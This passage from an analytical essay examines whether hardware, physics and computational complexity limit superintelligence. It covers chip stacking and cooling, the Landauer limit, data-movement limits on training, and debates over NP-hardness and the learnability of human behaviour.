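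The next important result came six years later. According to Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025), engineers from four American universities and the chip maker SkyWater built the first chip of this kind that both came from a commercial factory and clearly outperformed a flat one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that the chip has ordinary silicon transistors at the bottom, with memory cells and carbon-nanotube transistors formed above them at 415°C or less. It read data four times as fast and did four times as many calculations as a comparable flat chip of the same area.

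The flat chip in that comparison was not a modern GPU. SkyWater made the prototype with 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which leading chip makers were using in the early 2000s. Simulated versions with more layers ran AI programs up to 12 times as fast as flat designs. The researchers also see a path to improvements of 100 to 1,000 times in the energy-delay product, which multiplies the energy an operation uses by the time it takes. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy and takes a tenth of the time improves this product 100-fold. A 1,000-fold improvement could mean using about 32 times less energy and running about 32 times as fast, which is a large gain but much less than a 1,000-fold increase in speed.

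Heat can be a serious problem in stacked chips even when only one layer runs hot. imec (2025) simulated AI training on a GPU with memory stacked directly on top of it. Each stack contained twelve chips (eeNews Europe, *Imec tackles thermal limits in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures*). The GPU's peak temperature rose to just over 140°C, which is far too hot for it to operate. With the usual side-by-side layout and the same cooling, the peak was 69.1°C (TechRadar, *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*).

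The researchers then removed a layer from the bottom of the memory stacks, merged some memory chips, cooled the package from both sides and slowed the GPU. These changes lowered the peak temperature to 70.8°C, about the same as in the ordinary layout. Halving the GPU's clock speed took the peak from 120°C to below 100°C and made training steps 28% slower, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. The slowdown was presumably this small because the GPU had been waiting for data much of the time. These simulations suggest that memory can be stacked on processors with some loss of speed, but they provide little evidence about stacking 100 layers of busy logic.

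Such a stack would need coolant running through it. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford etched narrow water channels into silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre, about nine times the heat an H100 produces over the same area. With channels between all the layers, the cooling surface grows with the number of layers, so the *d*³/*d*² problem disappears. A stack of 100 H100s would give off 70 kilowatts. Water that warmed by 50°C could remove this heat at about 20 litres a minute, roughly the flow of two kitchen taps. If each layer with its channels were 0.4 millimetres thick, the stack would be 4 centimetres tall, while the same chips laid flat would cover a square 28 centimetres wide.

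Supplying the electricity would also be a problem. Chips run at roughly one volt, so the stack would need about 70,000 amperes, and the conductors would take up space needed for the signal wires and water channels. Nobody has built anything close to this. But the obstacles look like very hard engineering problems, and the cooling calculation gives no reason to think physics forbids it.

Neuromorphic machines copy the brain in another way, using artificial neurons that keep their memory close by and exchange pulses only when there is something to signal. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips and uses up to 2,600 watts. At the same efficiency, a machine with 10¹⁴ synapses, the low estimate for a human brain, would need about 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times as much power as a brain. This comparison is a bit unfair to Hala Point,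 which Intel says can run its neurons much faster than biological ones. But Hala Point uses flat chips and has only about 110 synapses per neuron, so it imitates the brain's signals much better than the brain's density.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell gives the most detailed argument that the brain's design is hard to beat. He thinks the brain uses at most about ten times as much energy as it must, given its size. If so, conventional computers will match the brain only as chips approach their limits, and efficient computers will have to resemble it.

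His calculation has one part for wires and one for synapses. For wires, he assumes that a reliable signal costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for each nanometre it travels, which fits measurements of real chips. The brain has around 10¹⁸ nanometres of axons and dendrites, a million kilometres in all, and he assumes that they carry about 10 bits a second. The power they need is then

10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

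He treats each synaptic signal as a multiplication with 8-bit precision. An analogue device needs about 100,000 electrons or ions to do this reliably, and at brain-like voltages all the brain's synapses would use 0.1 to 1 watt. The whole brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so by this estimate there isn't much waste to remove.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, rejects this analysis. The assumed energy loss per nanometre is the easiest step to question. It describes ordinary wires well, but no law of physics requires a signal to lose that much energy, and an optical fibre carries light for kilometres with little loss. Cannell accepts that optical signals are far better over long distances, but replies that light's wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the short connections inside a chip, and that his limit applies only to conventional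 computers. His claim is plausible with that restriction, but it doesn't set a limit for every possible machine.

His argument about temperature is much weaker. He uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates the heat that a hot object radiates to its temperature:

*P*/*A* = σ*T*⁴,

where *P*/*A* is power per unit of surface, σ is a constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. A brain giving off 10 watts from 0.01 square metres would settle at about 90°C if it had no other cooling. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin, and a brain a hundredth as wide would be nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun.

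Critics objected that the Stefan–Boltzmann law is the wrong law to use here. Brains and chips lose most of their heat to a moving fluid, such as blood, air or water, and hardly any by radiation. At the H100's 86 watts per square centimetre, the law predicts a temperature of about 1,700°C, but H100s stay below 100°C. The assumed area of 0.01 square metres is also too small. It is the area of one face of a ten-centimetre cube, and a sphere with the cube's volume has nearly five times as much surface.

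When a moving fluid cools a surface, the rise in temperature is roughly proportional to the heat per unit of surface. A hundredfold increase in heat density would therefore still be dangerous if the cooling stayed the same, but engineers can pump more coolant. Cannell agreed that both brains and GPUs need active cooling, and said the link between size and temperature wasn't one of his main claims.

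He makes a better case with the energy needed to move data. Suppose a computer stores a brain's connection strengths, about 10¹⁵ bits, in memory 3 centimetres from the processor. By his estimate for wires, reading them all once takes 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain doesn't have to move this data because each synapse stores its own connection strength. Only the neurons' signals travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses.

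Data centres avoid this problem by serving many users with each reading. If 1,000 copies of a mind ran in step, power use would fall to 300 watts per copy. But this works only while the copies have the same connection strengths. If each copy kept learning separately, as people do, these would diverge and most of the saving would disappear. Brain-like density would therefore be most valuable for machines that learn continuously as individuals.

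Artificial minds could be numerous even if they were less energy-efficient than brains. According to a comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, 5 terawatts, which is more than the world's power output, could run 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each.

Cannell's figures also allow for a speed superintelligence. He calculates that a brain-sized machine as efficient as the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's maximum rate of around 1,000 cycles a second. At a million cycles a second, it would use about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per unit of surface area as a GPU. By his numbers, if such a machine could be built, it could run 1,000 times faster than a brain on the power of four or five Rubin GPUs. At a billion cycles a second, it would need 10 megawatts, which he thinks would make it hotter than the Sun's surface.

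### One fast wire instead of many slow ones

None of this shows that intelligence needs dense physical wiring. A connection in an artificial neural network is a number in memory, so it doesn't need its own wire. A model with a trillion parameters has about a trillion connections, yet it runs on chips whose transistors each connect to only a few others. The brain's network should be compared with the network that the chip computes, but people often compare it with the chip's wires.

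Chips can do this because one wire can carry many signals in turn. An axon carries about 10 bits a second on average, while a wire on a chip can switch a billion times a second, so in principle one wire could carry the signals of 100 million axons. This uses more energy, because the chip has to move numbers to and from memory, but the network still works.

Distance isn't a barrier either. Many of the brain's axons carry signals at around 10 metres a second, so a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. A signal in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so in the same 15 milliseconds it covers

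0.015 / 0.000005 = 3,000 kilometres.

A machine spread across most of the United States could therefore pass a signal from one end to the other in the time a slow axon takes to carry one across a brain. For the fastest axons, the equivalent distance is 300 kilometres. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have to be smaller, about 3 kilometres across based on the slower axons and 300 metres based on the fastest. That would still fit on a large data-centre campus.

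The brain also sends little data over long distances. The corpus callosum has about 200 million axons, so if each carries 10 bits a second, the two halves of the brain exchange around 2 billion bits a second. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry about 51 trillion. Even if all 86 billion neurons sent their signals down the same fibre pair, they would use less than 2% of its capacity. Each signal would then have to be copied to thousands of synapses, but most of that copying could happen locally, at the receiving end.

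### Where data movement limits training

Training a model is harder to spread out than running a trained one. When many chips train one model, each works on part of the data or part of the model, and they have to keep combining their results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can get before combining results becomes a serious problem.

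Some steps have to happen in order. The model's layers pass their results to each other in sequence, and the model has to finish one batch of text and update its parameters before it starts the next. The shortest possible training time is therefore

*t* = 4*L* × τ × *D*/*b*,

where *L* is the number of blocks of layers in the model, τ is the shortest time for one multiplication and the communication that goes with it, *D* is the number of training tokens and *b* is the number of tokens in a batch. The 4 is there because each block needs two multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back.

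They assumed 100 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds per multiplication. If the number of tokens is 20 times the number of parameters, as it was for Chinchilla, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 430 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Extra chips wouldn't allow a larger model to be trained in that time, because the steps that take up the time must run one after another.

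Chips become inefficient well before then. For H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that data movement starts to leave a significant share of the arithmetic idle above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is only 40 times as much as Grok 4 used, and at fivefold growth a year a training run would reach it in late 2027. The result depends heavily on the hardware and the batches:

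| Assumption | Three-month run at which efficiency starts to drop, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s in eight-chip servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same chips, with fast links between all of them | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Eight-chip servers, with batches that grow much faster as models grow | 3 × 10³³ |

Nvidia's newer racks link 72 GPUs instead of eight, which is a step from the first row towards the second. Efficiency also falls gradually. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect that once links are the bottleneck, ten times as many chips might each work at about half their previous efficiency. Returns would diminish, but total output would still rise about fivefold.

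The size of a batch matters even more. Both limits grow with the square of *b*/*L*, so doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. Larger batches help only up to a point, because once a batch gives a good estimate of how to adjust the model's parameters, adding more text to it helps little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered their most favourable batch sizes rather optimistic. Since then, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has trained its V3 model on batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times as many as they assumed. V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and their formula gives a lower limit for such models at any given batch size, so the limit rises less than 256-fold. Their estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ still looks too low for today's methods.

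The limits also assume that training lasts three months. They grow with the square of the training time, so a six-month run could be four times as large, though the model might be out of date by the end.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about whether a very large training run could be spread over separate sites. In its example, 23 data centres in the eastern United States, with a total of 10 gigawatts of power, train a model with 72 trillion parameters. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects them. Each site works on its share of a batch for about 5 seconds, and then all the sites combine their corrections to the parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Sending them over links that carry 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second would take 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the trip along the fibre.

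Combining the corrections would therefore take less than 5% as long as processing the batch, and a 100-day run would finish at most five days late. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested a smaller version of this method, training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

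The plan relies on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size extrapolated from much smaller experiments. With DeepSeek's batches of 63 million tokens, each site would have less than 0.3 seconds of work between exchanges, and communication would take up almost half the time. Epoch AI also assumes that developers have solved the problem Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied, which is coordinating chips within each site. The plan is good evidence that distance between sites won't stop a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it doesn't show that data can move fast enough within each site.

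### Why brains stopped growing

Brains seem to support the idea that intelligence has a physical limit. Larger brains run into several problems at once, and Scientific American reports that some researchers think the human brain is already close to the limit of what neurons allow.

Wiring is one of the problems. As brains get larger, their axons get longer and take up a growing share of the volume, leaving less of it for the cells that do the computing. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Making axons thinner doesn't work either, because the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that below a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, random movements of a single protein can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals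 a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

Food also limits brain size. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. Gorillas and other great apes have smaller brains and may still spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support larger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. Birth is a further limit, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

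Most of these limits don't apply to computers. Birth doesn't limit a data centre's size, and it can use as much electricity as its owner can buy. A brain can't draw much extra power. Hard mental work uses only about 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think?* (2025). Evolution also has to build on existing neurons, while engineers can replace copper wire with optical fibre, which carries signals about two million times faster than the fastest axon.

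The wiring problem partly carries over to computers. Communication uses about four fifths of the energy in the human cortex, and in chips, moving data often uses more energy than the arithmetic. Larger machines have to devote more of their resources to communication, just as larger brains do. But the problem starts at a much larger size in computers. Signals take milliseconds to cross a brain the size of a melon, and a computer has to be hundreds or thousands of kilometres wide before its signals take as long. Even for brains, Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects only that each addition would be less worthwhile than the last.

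## Finding the ceilings set by physics and by hard problems

Some limits would remain even if engineers solved the problems of wiring and cooling. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum speed for signals, and some mathematical problems get harder so quickly with size that no computer could solve large cases. These limits would rule out superintelligence only if they were close to human ability, and the usual mistake is to show that a limit exists and then assume it is that close.

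### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat from erasing one bit, is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer with one gigawatt of power could erase at most

10⁹ / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

The heat is unavoidable because the basic laws of physics don't allow information to be destroyed. When a computer resets a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1, the record of the old value has to end up somewhere else, in the random motion of nearby atoms.

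Ordinary circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. One arithmetic operation takes many gates. The 4-bit multiplying circuit that Ho and colleagues analysed has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, and each adder contains several more gates. If each operation switches 30 transistors, their lowest estimate, and each switch erases one bit, a gigawatt allows about 10²⁸ operations a second.

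Real devices also need extra energy to be reliable. Heat jostles the atoms in a chip, and the chance that a jolt flips a stored bit is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier holding the bit in place. With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. A barrier 10 times higher cuts the chance to about 1 in 1,000, and one 100 times higher to about 1 in 10³⁰. Ho and colleagues therefore expect reliable transistors to need 10 to 100 times the minimum energy of *kT* ln 2. Today's chips use far more than that, mostly to charge wires and move data.

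The table shows how many minds a gigawatt could power at three levels of efficiency. It uses Carlsmith's and Dettmers's estimates of the brain's computing power, counts a 4-bit operation as one FLOP and leaves out memory.

| Efficiency | 4-bit operations per second | Minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | Minds at 10²¹ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Rubin, with cooling and networking | 1.4 × 10²² | 14 million | 14 |
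| Best conventional chips, central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 billion | 4,700 |
| Landauer limit, 30 erasures per operation | 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 10 million |

Rubin is about 700,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, or between 19 and 20 doublings. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, so closing the gap at that rate would take about 50 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* estimated in 2016 that the trend would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years. But conventional transistors would stop improving long before then, so the Landauer limit isn't the next obstacle for chip makers.

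A computer could even get below the limit if it avoided erasing anything, an approach called reversible computing. Its gates would have to keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. For example, a gate with inputs *A* and *B* could output *A* and a bit that shows whether *A* and *B* differ. Reversible computing would need very different circuits that change their voltages gradually, and nobody has made it competitive with ordinary chips. Cooling a computer also lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

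### Limits on speed

No signal can travel faster than light. Ho and colleagues note that light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so the parts of a larger machine can't all exchange signals within a cycle, but thinking doesn't require that. Judging by the speed of signals in the brain's slower axons, a machine about 3 kilometres wide could still think a thousand times faster than a person.

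For a million times human speed, the example Bostrom's book uses, the same reasoning gives a maximum width of 3 metres. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running one a million times faster would take about 29,000 Rubins, or 400 racks, but a cube 3 metres wide has room for only about 20. The speed of light is therefore a serious obstacle to this extreme form of speed superintelligence with anything like today's hardware, but not to a machine a thousand times faster than people.

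Matter itself also has a maximum computing speed. In quantum mechanics, the energy in a system limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another, and a mass *m* contains energy *mc*². In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann combined these facts to get a limit of

*mc*²/*h* ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second

for one kilogram, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. The physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem in 2000 and got a limit four times as high, about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Reversible computing doesn't avoid these limits, because they concern the energy a machine contains and not the energy it loses as heat.

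A computer could reach Lloyd's limit only by turning all its mass into usable energy, and it would then resemble a nuclear explosion more than a chip. His limit for one kilogram is 5 × 10²⁹ times Dettmers's estimate for a whole brain, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether computers can exceed people.

### How much computing Earth could support

The planet's energy supply sets a more useful limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that fundamental physics would allow about 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth. At 10²³ FLOP a year per simulated person, that would be enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, more than ten million times the world's population. If each worker also used as much energy as a person does today, the workforce could grow only 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

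The figure of 10⁴⁰ is plausible but generous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight reach Earth. Conventional chips with the efficiency in the table's middle row would need all of that power for a year to perform about 6.5 × 10³⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) uses a lower ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, because heat from computers could damage the environment. It assumes similarly efficient chips running on 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts. If that power came from nuclear reactors instead of sunlight, it would warm the planet by a little under 1°C before any climate feedbacks, so 1% is a sensible limit. Even this ceiling allows about 6 billion minds at Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s each, or 6 quadrillion at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

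Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. They concluded that fundamental limits are too distant to prevent such growth this century. They seem right that these limits wouldn't stop it from starting, but it might not last for the rest of the century. If energy use also grew by 30% a year, it would increase 1,000-fold in 26 years.

Computing capacity has been growing even faster. The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. If the world's total kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, it would reach the ceiling in *GATE* around 2047. Shortages of power and chips will almost certainly slow this growth before then, but the calculation shows how quickly exponential growth could reach even a very high ceiling.

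None of this shows that factories can make the chips. Airliners have flown at much the same speed since the 1960s, about a millionth of the speed of light, because flying faster burns too much fuel. Chips could likewise stop improving while their energy use is still hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer limit, if the next improvement cost more than buyers would pay. Using 1% of Earth's sunlight would take about 630 billion Rubins, or roughly 80 for every living person. Erdil and Besiroglu separate fundamental limits from engineering limits. Dettmers's argument is about engineering, so the distance from the Landauer limit doesn't address it.

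### Problems that outgrow any computer

More computing power also helps little if problems get harder faster than computers improve. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better methods avoid checking them all, but the best known method that guarantees the shortest route in every case still takes roughly twice as long for each extra city. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more cities in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Raising efficiency from Rubin's level to the Landauer limit would add about 19 cities.

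Computer scientists call problems like this NP-hard. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Many tasks that seem to need intelligence, such as planning, scheduling and finding proofs, are at least this hard in their general form.

Skeptics argue that a superintelligence would face the same limits as people and get only slightly further. Naam made a version of this argument about chemistry, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't simulate large molecules exactly. Naam suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence of the mind to be designed, an AI twice as capable as the team that built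 it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team, which is less capable than the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and could also use more computing than the original team had.

### Whether the limits lie near human ability

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) used both kinds of limit to argue against a "singularity", in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

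In his "limits of intelligence" argument, Walsh begins with physical limits such as the speed of light and adds that complex systems can have limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, a link between primates' brain size and the size of their social groups, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar ceiling. Walsh sees no reason to think people are close to it, but little reason to think it must be far above them.

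Walsh argues separately that faster computers will not be enough to solve the hardest problems. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. For example, no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Walsh accepts that AI often handles hard problems with heuristics, methods that usually work but come with no guarantee. But he thinks heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to find approximate answers to some problems.

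Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits may be so far away that no machine will reach them in practice. He had made many of Walsh's arguments a year before Walsh did, but thought a singularity more likely than not. He pointed out that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, because people can't solve them either and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

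They also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh observed that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the starting level, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 2. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink but whose total grows without limit. Shrinking improvements therefore don't prove a ceiling. But the total in his example grows very slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to reach 10.

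Parts of Yampolskiy's reply are weak, though his main point doesn't depend on them. He suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits from computational complexity, but researchers generally don't expect them to solve NP-hard problems quickly. He also speculates that the constants of physics might change, but that possibility gives no practical reason to expect smarter machines.

Many limits on human thinking have nothing to do with physics or complexity theory. Most people can repeat only three to seven digits in reverse order, and no theorem sets that limit. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the limits on all possible minds were the same as the human ones.

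### Why hard problems often turn out to be manageable

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern breaks the skeptical argument into steps and thinks nearly all of them fail. Skeptics argue that important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best machine can solve only slightly larger cases than people can. They add that solving these cases brings only slightly greater rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

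Complexity theory usually describes the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Programmers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 cities. If the time doubled with each added city, they could not have got past about a hundred. Planning software has also handled logical puzzles with over a million variables and 100 million conditions, although the general problem is NP-hard.

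Approximate answers are even easier to find. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, or less than 500 metres on a 1,000-kilometre trip. Approximation has also weakened Naam's example from chemistry, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins without simulating the physics exactly.

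People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need better vision if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Gwern applies this to prediction, using an idea attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we can predict stable processes and control unstable ones. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days. No amount of intelligence would change that relationship, but a small push at the right moment might steer an unstable system that nobody could predict.

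Gwern's other main argument is that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating of about 3,358, compared with a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, probably the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Chess is extremely hard to solve completely, but the program only has to make fewer mistakes than Carlsen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly says that dangerous robots wouldn't need to solve every NP-hard problem. They would only need better imperfect methods than ours.

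This works well for markets, wars and games, where performance relative to a rival matters most, but less well for science. Being slightly better than another researcher doesn't make a disease curable, so a superintelligence might outperform every human competitor and still fail to find a cure.

Brains provide some evidence that returns can still be large. A cat has about 760 million neurons, and a person has 113 times as many. If mental ability were like the worst case of the salesman's problem, people could handle problems only seven steps larger than a cat can, yet people have gone to the Moon. The comparison is rough, since language and accumulated knowledge account for much of the difference, but machines can use those too.

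The complexity argument is strongest in cryptography, where engineers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even at 10⁴⁰ operations a year and one operation per guess, trying them all would take 10³⁷ years, so a superintelligence probably couldn't break good encryption by searching for the key. But as Gwern points out, intelligence agencies often get round encryption by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs or intercepting computers in the post. A superintelligence could presumably do the same.

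### A proof about learning to behave like people

The most ambitious claim from complexity theory is that nobody can build human-level AI by training it on data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

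Their proof imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε,

where *s* is a situation, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin. This is a very low standard, so if even this is intractable, building a convincing artificial person should be harder still.

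The proof connects this task to a problem known to be NP-hard. In that problem, a source supplies yes-or-no questions with answers. Either some short, fast program answers all of them correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to determine which. If the engineer had a fast method that could learn from any source of examples, she could apply it to these questions and test the resulting program on new ones. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect one exists, so her method would quickly solve an NP-hard problem, which most researchers think is impossible.

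Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in this reasoning. The proof assumes a method that can learn from any source of examples that a fast program could generate. The engineer only needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, mostly follow the rules. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn from human behaviour. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, summarises the theorem with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

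Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. The same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. Learning gets easier if the examples include the written steps. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn the task, but that failure would be uninteresting. He claims to have shown only that the published proof fails to rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is possible.

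His criticism looks correct, and language models are evidence for it. Choosing the next word is a kind of human behaviour. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would almost never be right. This shows that human behaviour is far from the worst case, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes how difficulty grows as situations get larger. Children also learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. If they can do so only because brains have useful assumptions built in, developers can try to build such assumptions into machines.

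Even a correct proof would cover only machines that learn to imitate people. Superintelligence requires outperforming people, which a machine can sometimes do without imitating them. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

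## Deciding whether a new paradigm is needed

Even if physics and mathematics leave plenty of room above human ability, today's methods might not get there. Skeptics who expect them to fall short usually rely on two premises:

1. Present methods will level off below superintelligence.
2. Nobody is close to finding what would replace them.

If both premises are true, superintelligence is a long way off. If only the first is true, it arrives later, after someone finds a better method and builds it at scale. Evidence for the first premise comes from the mistakes models make and how they respond to more training. Evidence for the second has to come from the history of research, such as how often important new methods appear and how quickly companies adopt them. The usual mistake is to argue for the first premise at length and take the second for granted.

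Ilya Sutskever accepts the first premise but not the second. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but he expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years (*Ilya Sutskever*). Demis Hassabis is less sure of the first premise. The newsletter Transformer reports that he sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

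### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a good model of how the world works and what actions lead to. His alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. In a version for robots, *x* is what the system sees now, *a* is an action and *y* is what it sees afterwards. Predicting every pixel of *y* would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves, so an encoder first compresses both views into short lists of numbers. Training then reduces the error

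‖*P*(Enc(*x*), *a*) − Enc(*y*)‖²,

where Enc is the encoder and *P* predicts the compressed result of the action. An encoder that gave the same output for everything would make this error zero, so designers have to add something that prevents it. Once trained, the system can try out actions in its model and choose the one with the best predicted result.

LeCun also has a mathematical objection to models writing one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.1%, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct. But the formula counts only mistakes that models can't fix, and models can often notice and fix their mistakes. A model that succeeds at half of its million-token jobs must make an unfixable mistake less than once per million tokens. The objection therefore looks much weaker now that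 models can finish tasks that take people days.

Learning to drive is a better test of LeCun's view. He points out that people learn in about ten hours of practice. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours in Florida, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as many, and still makes odd mistakes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Waymo's total isn't the minimum it needed and a teenager has had years of practice at seeing. Still, language models can't drive at all, even after being trained on every driving manual.

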